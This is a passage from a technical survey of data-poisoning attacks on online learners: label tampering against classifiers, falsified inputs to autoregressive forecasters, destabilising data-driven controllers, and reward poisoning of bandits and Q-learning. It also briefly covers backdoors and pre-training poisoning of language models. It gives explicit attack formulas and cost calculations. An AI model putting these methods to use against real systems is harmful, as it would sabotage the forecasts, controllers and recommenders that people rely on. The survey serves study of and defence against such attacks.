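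where $g_{\text{per}}$ is the perturbation cost now, $g_{\text{nef}}$ is the expected nefarious cost after the update, and $\kappa$ is the weight on that next step. For the linear student they set $\kappa = D/\eta$, where $D$ is the number of input signals and $\eta$ the learning rate.

In the experiments that weight, $\kappa$, is 50. The effect of a push on the student fades by $\eta/D$, or 2 per cent, per step, so its total effect is about 50 times its effect at the next step. The weight therefore accounts for the push's effect on all later steps. At $C = 1$, the same attacker with $\kappa = 1$ would stop pushing when the student had gone 2 per cent of the way, instead of half.

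With this adjustment, greedy attacks did almost as well as clairvoyant ones. On the linear student, with one example per batch, the two attackers chose similar mixtures on the same stream and drove the student along almost the same path. The greedy attacker usually altered labels somewhat more, except where the clairvoyant attacker made very large changes. An attacker that knows the stream can concentrate its changes on the examples where they have the most effect. Clairvoyant attacks had the lowest running cost, greedy attacks were just above them, and constant mixtures had the highest.

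The greedy attack still involves some planning, but only to set a single number, $\kappa$. In the experiments, the attacker tunes it beforehand by simulating the student's long-run behaviour on past data.

### Why the earlier greedy attacks failed

Margiotta and colleagues don't discuss the poor greedy results of Zhang and colleagues, so the explanation here is an inference from the two sets of formulas. In the clustering test, the greedy attacker's cost function included the model just after the update, but counted it only once. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total benefit of a push is about 50 times its benefit at the next step, so the greedy attacker ignored nearly all of it.

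The running-mean example, with the same learning rate, discount factor and $\lambda = 10$, shows how much this matters. The figures were calculated for that example and come from neither paper.

| Attacker | Weight $\kappa$ on the next step | First push | Where the mean settles | Total discounted cost | Share of the best saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
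| Greedy | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 909 | 15% |
| Greedy | 30 | 2.91 | 0.75 | 384 | 99% |
| Greedy | 50 | 4.76 | 0.83 | 424 | 93% |
| Greedy | 100 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 622 | 61% |
| Optimal policy | – | 2.47 | 0.83 | 379 | 100% |

A greedy attacker who gives the next step a weight of 1 achieves 15 per cent of the possible saving, close to the 11 per cent in the clustering test. Raising the weight to 30 increases the share to 99 per cent.

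The weight can also be too high. A weight of 100 is $1/\eta$, the counterpart of $D/\eta$ for this learner. It does not account for discounting, so the attacker pushes almost four times as hard at the start as the optimal policy does and wastes much of the effort. Margiotta and colleagues measured costs only after the student had settled, so their results leave out this early waste. Zhang and colleagues counted costs from the first step. The claim that greedy attacks are nearly optimal is therefore safer for holding a learner in place than for getting it there.

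### Smaller batches and sharper control

With smaller batches, chance no longer averages out, and the optimal attack has no simple formula. The greedy attack does. For normally distributed inputs, Margiotta and colleagues find that the student settles on average at

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

At $C = 1$ this gives:

| Batch size $P$ | Average position $d$ | Average mixture $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
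| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When examples arrive one at a time, the attacker can mix in more of the target when the teacher and the target disagree strongly about an example, and less when they don't. The examples with strong disagreement also move the student most. In a large batch, the attacker has to use the same mixture for every example. Attacking one example at a time therefore moves the student further while mixing in less of the target overall.

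An attacker who chooses a separate mixture for every example regains this advantage but needs more computation. The student then settles at $1/(C/3+1)$, or 0.75 at $C = 1$, for any batch size.

But the size of this effect depends on how the attack is penalized. The penalty is on the mixture $a$, not on the distance each label moves, so a large change to a label is penalized no more than a small one with the same $a$. At $C = 1$, the average squared change to the labels is almost four times as large with single examples as with very large batches. If the penalty were on that squared change instead, the same derivation would give $1/(C+1)$ for every batch size, and the advantage would disappear. A shop that looks for unusually large corrections to its labels would in effect impose this second penalty.

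The attacker may also reach only a fraction $q$ of each batch, for example because the shop has a trusted source of labels. The student then settles at

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{qP+2}\,C + 1}$$

For large batches this is about $1/(C/q+1)$, as if the penalty on tampering, $C$, had been multiplied by $1/q$. At $C = 1$, an attacker who can alter a tenth of each batch ($q = 0.1$) moves the student only about 9 per cent of the way.

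If the penalty for altering labels is small enough, an attack could in principle still push the student past the halfway point, where accuracy collapses. But an attacker who controls a tenth of a large batch would have to shift labels five times as far from the honest ones as the target's labels are to hold the student there. The theory sets no limit on labels, but real systems usually do. If altered labels must lie between the honest ones and the target's, then in large batches the student can move at most a fraction $q$ of the way to the target, where $q$ is the attacker's share of the data. An attacker with less than half the data therefore can't reverse a linear classifier.

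For small $q$ the distance is proportional to $q$, so the student's squared error grows as $q^2$. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove the same quadratic growth for smooth models when a fixed share of the training data is poisoned and no attacker reacts to the model. In their language-model training runs, however, the fitted power wasn't a whole number, so the quadratic rule may not apply to language models. They suggest that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal, could explain the difference.

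### Neural networks and real images

Margiotta and colleagues also attacked a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. They could not compute the clairvoyant attack for it because the optimisation problem was too far from convex. Their reinforcement learning attacker could not handle the whole network either, so it observed only the last layer. Greedy attacks did best on the attacker's objective among those they could run, but without the clairvoyant attack as a benchmark, the comparison does not show how close to optimal they were. The evidence for near-optimality covers only the linear student and a single artificial neuron.

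The image experiments tested only greedy attacks, on two tasks: telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cats from dogs in CIFAR10. The digit attacks targeted a logistic regression and LeNet, a small image network, both of which updated all their weights. The cat and dog attacks targeted VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks already trained on other photographs. In every case, the student moved towards the target as the penalty on the attack fell, accuracy collapsed once that penalty dropped below a threshold, and batch size affected the results.

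These results support the theory less broadly than the list of networks suggests. VGG11 and ResNet18 updated only their last layer, which had ten inputs, so the attacker was steering a small, nearly linear model on top of fixed features. LeNet is the only deep network that updated all its layers, and its results come from single runs because tuning $\kappa$ took so long. The labels also came from a trained teacher network, which gives graded scores instead of a plain "cat" or "dog".

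Other assumptions favour the attacker. Inputs arrive independently from one distribution, the learner has no defence, and the attack has unlimited time. But a kettle seller may have only until the shop stops training its filter. Margiotta and colleagues note that attacks make complex models learn more slowly, so a deadline could come well before the learner settles.

### Hard labels and later theory

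El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, study an attacker who can only swap one class label for another. In each round the attacker sees part of the batch and may flip a limited share of the labels in it. Under their greedy rule, the attacker scores every possible flip by how far it turns the batch's gradient away from the honest one, then makes the highest-scoring flips. They prove that for multi-class logistic regression, no other choice of flips turns the gradient further within a single round.

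A fixed allowance in each round determines how much this attacker alters, so it only has to choose the labels. It doesn't need a weight like $\kappa$. When tampering is penalized, the attacker has to weigh the immediate penalty against the later benefit to decide how much to alter.

On images of ten digits and ten kinds of object, greedy flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones. For the same total number of flips, an attacker who saw more of the batch often reduced accuracy more than one who could flip a larger share of a smaller part. As with small batches, the attacker gains by choosing which examples to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave open how much further a planned sequence of flips would reduce accuracy, because the long-run problem has too many combinations to search.

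Greedy attacks can be suboptimal even when the data doesn't arrive in a stream. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) gives an example in which adding the best single point and then the best second point does less damage than adding the best pair.

Bose and colleagues provide the most useful theory for deciding how good a one-step attack can be. Let $\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be the damage done by the current model and $\theta'$ the model after the next update. They prove that for any function $h$ of the model, no attacker's long-run average damage can exceed

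$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta')\big] + \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - h(\theta) \Big)$$

where $z$ ranges over the examples the attacker may supply. The function $h$ acts as an estimate of the future damage that follows from having a given model. If the estimate is exactly right, choosing the example that maximises $\mathbb{E}[h(\theta')]$ at each step is an optimal attack, and looking further ahead adds nothing. The weighted next-step cost of Margiotta and colleagues amounts to a guess at this function, and the unweighted cost in the earlier study was a poor guess.

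The defender can use the same function, since every choice of $h$ gives a valid limit on the damage and a better choice gives a tighter one. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions because they can compute the limit for them. In their image tests, with 1 to 5 per cent of examples poisoned, they tried label flips and attacks that followed the gradient of the current model's loss. All of these did less damage than the limit allowed. The gap could mean that a planned attack would do more harm, or only that the limit is loose.

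## How are time-series forecasts and data-driven controllers manipulated?

An *autoregressive* forecaster predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent ones. If it uses the last $d$ values, the forecast is

$$\hat x_{t+1} = \theta_1 x_t + \theta_2 x_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d+1}$$

To look further ahead, the forecaster treats its own predictions as observations and repeats the calculation. Suppose the shop uses such a model to decide how many kettles to order, and measures weekly sales relative to their usual level. With a single coefficient of 0.8, if sales are 100 above the usual level this week, the forecast is 80 above it for next week and 64 above it for the week after.

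The kettle seller wants large orders and could interfere in two ways. Changing the latest sales figures raises the next forecasts but leaves the coefficient at 0.8. The model learns from altered data only if the seller changes the older record from which the shop calculates the coefficient, and this alters every forecast until the shop next refits the model.

Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies a forecaster whose coefficients never change. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) also studies an attack on a fixed forecaster. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) instead studies attacks on the fitted coefficients, and explicitly classes the 2016 attack as one on a model already in use.

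### Falsifying the inputs of a fixed forecaster

The 2016 paper's running example is a forecaster with $d = 2$ and coefficients 0.5 and −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, it predicts 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. The attacker sees Monday's and Tuesday's values before changing either, as a company falsifying its past accounts would.

Every forecast is a linear function of the inputs, so the attacker can write all of them as $H(x + \delta)$, where $x$ holds the true inputs, $\delta$ the changes, and $H$ is a matrix calculated from the coefficients. The best attack solves

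$$\min_{\delta} \; \big\|H(x+\delta) - r\big\|_W^2 \quad \text{subject to limits on } \delta$$

where $r$ is the series of forecasts the attacker wants and $W$ sets how much each day matters. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve without the risk of stopping at a poor local optimum.

Some targets are impossible, such as forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because a forecaster that predicts 1 and then 10 must predict 4.4 next. Even to get the first two forecasts, the attacker would have to make drastic changes, replacing Monday's value with −14.9 and Tuesday's with −15.8.

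Alfeld and colleagues give three examples of limits on the attacker. A hacker who controls a network of infected computers can add a limited number of false page visits per day but can't remove real ones. A gas trader can inflate past figures only up to a total set by the trader's fixed stock. A paper mill can raise or lower its electricity use at a cost the researchers approximate as quadratic, and the best attack then has an explicit formula.

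The attacker may not need inside information about the model. Someone who knows that $d = 2$, sees the three forecasts above and knows Tuesday's value can solve two equations for the two coefficients.

In tests on 1,000 random models, the optimal attack did much better than two simpler ones. The first tried 100 random changes and kept the best. The second, which the paper calls greedy, optimised the most recent value first and then worked backwards. It differs from the greedy attacks in earlier sections because it considers every forecast but changes only one input at a time.

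Alfeld and colleagues also fitted a model with $d = 5$ to US natural gas prices from 2014. When they varied the largest change allowed to each input, the greedy attack was always close to optimal, and it came closer as the limit tightened. This is probably because most changes reach their maximum under a tight limit, so the attacker only has to choose their direction.

The 2016 paper leaves for future work a weaker attacker, who must settle Monday's change before seeing Tuesday's value.

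### Changing what the forecaster observes

Chen and Zhu study attacks that unfold over time, in which the attacker disturbs the process being forecast instead of falsifying the data. The forecaster therefore observes true values of the disturbed process. The attacker aims to make the forecasts follow a target path with as little effort as possible.

In the notation of optimal control, the state $x_t$ is now the condition of the environment, including whatever past values the forecaster uses. The control input $u_t$ is the disturbance. When the environment and the forecaster are both linear, the problem takes the form

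$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{forecast}_t = M x_t$$

$$\min \; \mathbb{E} \sum_t \Big( \lambda\,\|M x_t - r_t\|^2 + \|u_t\|^2 \Big)$$

The forecast is thus a linear measurement of the state, and the attacker wants that measurement to follow $r_t$. The attacker's problem is a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), one of the few optimal control problems with an exact and easily computed solution. The best disturbance is $u_t = k_t - K_t x_t$, where the attacker calculates $K_t$ and $k_t$ by working backwards from the last step. Only $k_t$ depends on the target, and it depends on all the later target values, so an attacker who wants a spike in the forecast next month starts preparing for it now. Random shocks with a mean of zero raise the expected cost but don't change the best policy, so the attacker doesn't need to know how large they will be.

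The kettle seller could disturb sales by buying kettles. Suppose 80 per cent of any rise in sales carries over to the next week, because kettles that sell well appear higher on the shop's site. The seller would have to add 100 to the latest sales figure every week to keep the forecast at 80 by falsification. Buying 100 kettles in the first week and 20 in each later week has the same effect, because 80 of the previous week's 100 extra sales carry over.

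Each week, the seller's cost is the square of the number bought plus the squared gap between the forecast and 80. The results below cover ten weeks of a made-up example without random shocks. The greedy seller considers only the next forecast.

| Attacker | Purchases, weeks 1 to 4 | Forecast after week 1 | Forecast after week 5 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | None | 0 | 0 | 64,000 |
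| Greedy | 39, 27, 21, 18 | 31 | 59 | 11,500 |
| LQR | 56, 34, 25, 21 | 44 | 74 | 9,200 |

The greedy attack costs 25 per cent more than the LQR attack but still achieves 96 per cent of the possible saving. It did far worse against the slow learners in earlier sections, where one manipulation affected the model for a hundred steps or more. Here each purchase loses two-thirds of its effect within five weeks, so the greedy attack loses less by ignoring later effects.

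The LQR solution doesn't apply when the environment is nonlinear, as real environments often are. In that case, Chen and Zhu's attacker uses model predictive control. If the attacker also doesn't know how the environment or the forecaster works, it first estimates a model from observed behaviour, a step called *system identification*, and plans with that model. For example, the kettle seller would have to buy some kettles to find out how sales respond.

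This attack becomes stronger if the shop keeps refitting its forecaster. If the shop recalculated its coefficient by least squares, without a constant term, using only the ten weeks of the LQR attack, it would get 1.02 instead of 0.8, and the model would predict that high sales never fade. Including a longer record of unmanipulated sales would dilute the effect, but an attacker who disturbs the process can alter both the inputs and the training data with the same purchases.

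### Changing the fitted coefficients

To fit an autoregressive model, the forecaster turns the series into a table in which each row contains a target value and the $d$ values before it. Most values therefore appear in several rows, sometimes as the target and sometimes as an input. Earlier attacks on linear regression changed only the targets or only the inputs, so they don't apply here.

The two roles can conflict. For example, least squares fits a coefficient of exactly 0.8 to the record 100, 80, 64 and 51.2. Adding 10 to the last value, which is only an answer, raises the coefficient to 0.831. Adding 10 to the third value, which is both an answer and an input, raises it only to 0.810. As an answer, the higher third value makes sales appear to persist more, but as an input it makes them appear to fall more steeply afterwards.

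In their 2019 paper, Alfeld and colleagues split the gradient into two parts, one for how the coefficients depend on the table and one for how the table depends on the original series. The attacker multiplies the two, takes a small step, brings the changes back within the permitted range and repeats. If the forecaster also rescales the data before fitting, the attacker multiplies by one more matrix. This is batch poisoning, because the attacker sees and alters the whole record before the forecaster fits the model.

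The paper tests the attack on 100 artificial series of 100 daily values, each with a model that used the previous seven days. The attacker's loss was half the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and a target. For targets at a distance of 1.29, the average loss was 0.39 when the total change to the series had a length of at most 0.25, and 0.29 when the limit was 2. The paper concludes that even the smallest changes moved the model surprisingly far.

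That conclusion looks doubtful. By the paper's definitions, the loss without an attack would be 0.84, so the first 0.25 of change would have to reduce the loss more than four times as much as the next 1.75. Least squares normally responds far more evenly to small changes. Extending the reported figures back to a budget of zero gives a loss of about 0.42, which suggests that the targets were closer than stated and the smallest attack achieved little.

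### Deep forecasters

Recent research has moved to neural networks that forecast many series at once, and the same distinction applies. Some attacks change the inputs of a trained network. For example, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* finds that small input changes sharply reduce the accuracy of forecasters built on language models, and that the attacker doesn't need access to the model's gradients.

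Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) point out a practical flaw in most attacks of this kind. A forecaster makes each prediction from a window of recent values, and successive windows overlap. If it updates hourly and looks back 96 hours, the same reading appears in 96 windows. Attacks that optimise each window separately can give that reading 96 different false values, which is impossible in a real data feed. Their reported damage may therefore overstate what an attacker could do in practice. Chen and Zhu's attacker avoids the problem because each disturbance happens once and every later window contains its result.

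Recent work on training-time attacks has focused mostly on backdoors, in which a pattern in the input series triggers the model to forecast a shape that the attacker has chosen. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) backdoors long-range forecasters by poisoning 1 per cent of the training data. It extends the length of forecast that a backdoor can control from 12 steps to 720, and more than halves the gap between the forecast and the attacker's chosen shape on the targeted series. But the attacker also customises the training process, so the kettle seller, who can only influence data, couldn't carry out this attack as described.

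In earlier backdoors, the false forecast began as soon as the trigger appeared. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a delay between the two. In their traffic example, an attacker interferes at one moment and produces congestion patterns on three roads at three later moments. The delay would make it harder for an investigator to connect the false forecast with its cause.

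Defences designed for other kinds of data seem to transfer poorly to forecasting. *TimeGuard* examines thirteen common ones and finds that they often fail. It proposes a method that trains on each measured series separately, starting with a small pool of examples judged reliable. The method gradually adds examples that resemble those already in the pool and whose future values the model predicts well. The method protected forecasters against a range of backdoors with little loss of normal accuracy.

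These backdoor attacks poison a historical record before training, so they don't exploit a forecaster's later updates.

### Controllers designed from recorded data

Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of a machine before designing a controller for it. In *data-driven control*, they calculate the controller directly from a recording of how the machine responded to test inputs. An attacker who alters that recording can make them design the wrong controller.

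Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, consider a linear system

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$$

and an engineer who wants a feedback rule $u_k = K x_k$ that brings the state back to zero. The attacker leaves the recorded inputs alone and replaces the recorded states with those of a system in which $A + \delta I$ takes the place of $A$. The paper proves that if $|\delta| \ge 2$, every feedback rule that would stabilise the false system makes the real one unstable.

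With one variable this is easy to check. Suppose the real system is $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$ and the attacker uses $\delta = -2$, so it appears to be $x_{k+1} = -0.8\,x_k + u_k$. To stabilise the apparent system, the engineer must choose $K$ between −0.2 and 1.8. The real system then multiplies its state by $1.2 + K$ at every step, which is more than 1 for any such $K$. If the engineer picks 0.8, which looks ideal, the state doubles at each step.

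With more variables, the same argument applies to the eigenvalues, the factors by which a linear system multiplies certain combinations of its variables at each step. Each eigenvalue of the real controlled system equals an eigenvalue of the apparent system minus $\delta$. The apparent system's eigenvalues all have absolute values below 1, so if $|\delta|$ is at least 2, the real system's eigenvalues all have absolute values above 1.

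Digge and colleagues also show that no smaller uniform shift guarantees success, because some feedback rule would then stabilise both systems. But a smaller shift can still succeed if the engineer chooses a different rule. With $\delta = -1$ in the example above, a gain of −0.5 would stabilise both systems, while a gain of 0.5 would stabilise only the false one. An attacker who knew how the engineer chooses a gain could often succeed with a smaller change.

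The attacker needs no model of the machine in advance. In a linear system, any weighted combination of recorded steps is also a possible step. The attacker finds weights that make the inputs cancel out and the starting states add up to the falsification made so far. Combining the next states with the same weights gives the falsification as the real system would have carried it forward, and the attacker then adds the shift. This works only because the recording contains enough information to determine $A$ and $B$ exactly, so the attacker is in effect identifying the system from the same data as the engineer.

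Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and a 15-step recording. The attack moved every eigenvalue of the real controlled system outside the stable range, even with moderate measurement noise, though stronger noise required a larger shift. The falsified states also grew exponentially during the recording, which would give an engineer who expected the machine to settle down reason to be suspicious. The paper's inequality implies this growth for any system with at least one naturally stable eigenvalue, since the shift makes that eigenvalue unstable in the false data.

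Interfering with the system during the test can have a similar effect to altering the recording. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies this as a defence. An outsider observes a system to learn the most damaging feedback attack against it, again by solving a linear-quadratic problem. The defender, who knows the system, temporarily adds a feedback input. The outsider then learns the best attack on the altered system, but the defender removes the input before the attack begins.

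The deception works whatever learning method the outsider uses, because it changes the system that generates the data. The defender chooses feedback that brings the learned attack close to a harmless one, with a penalty on the size of the feedback. In a simulated aircraft, the benefit depended on the weight the outsider placed on effort. At a weight of 0.2, deception prevented the attack from making the aircraft unstable. At 0.4, it reduced the total squared deviation by 65 per cent, and at 0.6 by only 4 per cent.

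The roles can also be reversed, which Fotiadis and colleagues describe as mathematically easier. An attacker who knows the system disturbs it while its owner learns an ordinary LQR controller. In an example not taken from the paper, a system follows $\dot x = x + u$, so its state grows without control, and its owner weights squared deviation and squared effort equally. The correct controller is $u = -2.41\,x$, which makes the state decay. If the attacker adds $-2x$ while the owner collects data, the system seems stable on its own, and the owner learns the much weaker $u = -0.41\,x$. Once the attacker stops, the state grows at a rate of 0.59.

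## How are bandits and reinforcement learning agents misled through their rewards?

Bandits and reinforcement learning agents choose actions and learn from the resulting rewards, whereas the learners in the previous sections train on whatever data reach them. The online shop might use a bandit to decide which of two kettles to recommend to each visitor, with a reward of 1 if the visitor marks the recommendation as helpful and 0 otherwise. An attacker who alters the rewards can make the bandit stop recommending the better kettle, and it then no longer collects the data that would reveal its mistake.

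The simplest problem of this kind is the *stochastic multi-armed bandit*. In every round the learner chooses, or "pulls", one of $K$ options called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean $\mu_i$, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Its *regret* is the total expected reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm. To keep regret low, it has to occasionally try arms that look worse, because their low rewards so far may be due to chance.

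The UCB algorithm (for "upper confidence bound") does this by pulling the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_i$ is how many times the learner has pulled it, and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term, a bonus for uncertainty, shrinks each time the learner pulls the arm and otherwise grows very slowly. The learner therefore keeps returning to every arm, but less and less often.

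### Why the cost grows so slowly

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. To make the learner pull an inferior target arm almost every time, the attacker lowers the reward whenever the learner pulls any other arm and leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

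Suppose first that the attacker knows the means and there are two arms. The better arm's mean exceeds the target's by $\Delta$, and the attacker subtracts $\Delta + \varepsilon$ from each of its rewards. The better arm now looks worse than the target by $\varepsilon$. Many bandit algorithms guarantee a regret of at most $C \log T$ over $T$ rounds, for some constant $C$ that depends on the problem. Measured in the altered rewards, every pull of the better arm adds $\varepsilon$ to the regret, so the learner can pull it only $C \log T / \varepsilon$ times on average. The attacker pays for those pulls and no others:

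$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; (\Delta + \varepsilon)\,\frac{C \log T}{\varepsilon}$$

The attack therefore exploits the learner's efficiency. The faster an algorithm abandons arms that look bad, the fewer rewards the attacker has to alter.

In the shop, suppose visitors find a rival's kettle helpful 90 per cent of the time and the seller's kettle 50 per cent of the time. The attacker makes the rival's look like 30 per cent by deleting two of every three positive responses to it, an average change of 0.6 per recommendation. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common version of the algorithm, UCB1, uses a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / N_i}$. Its standard guarantee limits the expected pulls of an arm that looks worse by $\varepsilon$ to

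$$\frac{8 \ln T}{\varepsilon^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a million visitors, this is about 2,770 recommendations of the rival's kettle, so the attacker changes rewards by at most about 1,660 units in total. The shop recommends the worse kettle more than 997,000 times and loses about 399,000 units of reward. Without the attack, the same guarantee would limit recommendations of the worse kettle to about 700. For a billion visitors, the maximum total change to rewards would be only about 50 per cent higher.

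A larger change to each reward makes the attack cheaper overall, because the learner gives up sooner:

| How good the rival's kettle looks | Average change per recommendation | Recommendations of it, at most | Total change, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 11,060 | 5,530 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2,770 | 1,660 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 695 | 556 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 446 | 402 |

These are upper limits. If we ignore chance, UCB1 recommends the rival's kettle only while the exploration bonus exceeds the apparent gap of 0.2, which gives about 690 recommendations rather than the limit of 2,770.

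Raising the target's rewards would require a far larger total change. If the attacker made the seller's kettle look perfect, the learner would recommend it almost every time, and the attacker would have to add an average of 0.5 to the reward each time, for a total of nearly 500,000.

### When the attacker has to estimate the means

In practice the attacker doesn't know the means either. The attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB keeps its own estimates. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to satisfy

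$$\hat\mu_i \;\le\; \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - \Delta_0$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average as the learner sees it and $\hat\mu_K$ is the target's. The term $\beta(N_K)$ allows for error in the target's average and shrinks as the learner pulls the target more. The attacker chooses the extra margin $\Delta_0$. UCB returns to an arm only while its bonus exceeds that margin, so with high probability it pulls each non-target arm at most $2 + 9\sigma^2 \log T / \Delta_0^2$ times.

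An attacker who knows $T$ in advance can set $\Delta_0$ in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, large enough to keep the learner away after a few pulls. The total change to the rewards then grows only as $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also achieves this rate, and shows that its attack is nearly optimal by proving a lower bound on the total change any attack needs.

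In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB pulled the inferior arm in 156 rounds without the attack and in all but two rounds with it. The attacker never alters an arm's first reward, so it changed about one reward. Jun and colleagues also attacked the $\epsilon$-greedy algorithm, which usually pulls the arm with the highest average and sometimes picks one at random. Over 10,000 rounds, the attack raised the number of pulls of the inferior arm from 6 to 9,994.

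These results assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount. A single altered reward can keep UCB away from an arm only if it is far below the usual range, but the shop's learner would never receive a reward below 0. Jun and colleagues leave bounded and discrete rewards to future work. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proposes a detection method and finds that it easily detects earlier attacks on UCB1 and $\epsilon$-greedy.

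The attacker also has to intercept every reward. Jun and colleagues argue that this is possible in large systems, where separate modules choose the arm, record the reward and update the policy. The kettle seller can't intercept rewards and would have to send fake visitors who call the rival's kettle unhelpful and the seller's helpful. In the example above, more than 29 per cent of all visitors would have to be fake. They would have to keep coming, so their number would grow in proportion to $T$.

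### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need to know the learner's algorithm. Their attack, ACE, estimates the gap between the pulled arm and the target from the original rewards, then subtracts that gap plus an allowance for error:

$$\big[\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_K + \beta(N_i) + \beta(N_K)\big]_+$$

Both averages in this formula use the rewards before tampering, and the brackets mean that the attacker never subtracts a negative amount. Liu and Shroff state that, with high probability, this attack works against every algorithm with logarithmic regret, while the total subtracted from the rewards is also logarithmic.

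The logarithmic attack cost looks doubtful for UCB. Under ACE, a non-target arm looks worse than the target only by the allowance for error, which shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve. UCB's bonus for the arm also shrinks with more pulls, but the gap it has to overcome is shrinking too, so the learner keeps returning to the arm. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the number of non-target pulls grows approximately as $T^{0.56}$. This would still be a vanishing share of all rounds, so the attack would succeed, but its cost would exceed the theorem's bound. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than the specialised attack of Jun and colleagues against $\epsilon$-greedy, and a much higher one against UCB.

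Liu and Shroff also consider a news site that records clicks all day and updates its bandit algorithm at night. The attacker can see the day's data before changing any of it, as in batch poisoning, and looks for the smallest change that makes the target arm the likely next choice. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 recorded rewards, every attack succeeded. Relative to the size of the rewards, the change was below 10 per cent for $\epsilon$-greedy, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling (which picks arms by sampling from a probability distribution over their expected rewards) and 2 per cent for UCB.

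Both papers let the attacker act after seeing which arm the learner has pulled. Algorithms built to resist corruption usually have guarantees against a weaker attacker, who must decide how to corrupt the rewards before the learner chooses an arm.

### How large must the changes be?

In *reinforcement learning*, an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. The learner, or agent, therefore has to weigh immediate rewards against later ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study attacks on *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes an action, receives reward $r_t$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$, it updates one entry:

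$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big(r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big)$$

The attacker chooses $\delta_t$, between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and wants the agent to prefer particular actions in certain states. In the control problem, the state consists of the table and the latest step of experience, the control input is $\delta_t$, and the attacker's loss is 1 for every round in which the preferences given by the table don't match the target.

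Adding $\Delta$ to every reward raises every value by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no attack can push any value further than this from its correct level. To reverse the agent's preference between two actions whose correct values differ by $G$, the attacker must lower one value and raise the other, so it needs $2\Delta/(1-\gamma) \ge G$. This gives the first two thresholds below. The third comes from an attack that Zhang and colleagues construct.

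One example has five states in a row. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to move left, into the wall, whenever it is in the left-most state.

| Threshold | Formula | In the example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\Delta_1$ | $\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}$ × the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent still learns the correct policy |
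| $\Delta_2$ | $\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}$ × the largest gap the attacker must overcome | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker can't enforce the target policy |
| $\Delta_3$ | $\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}$ × the same gap | 0.132 | Above it, an attack that ignores the agent's table succeeds |
| $\Delta_4$ | None; found by simulation | 1 | Above it, a fast attack that reads the table succeeds |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the third threshold is 19 times the second, and the theory doesn't determine what happens between the two. In the experiments, attacks succeeded with $\Delta = 0.1$, below the third threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones, which raises the first threshold.

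### Why it helps to watch the agent

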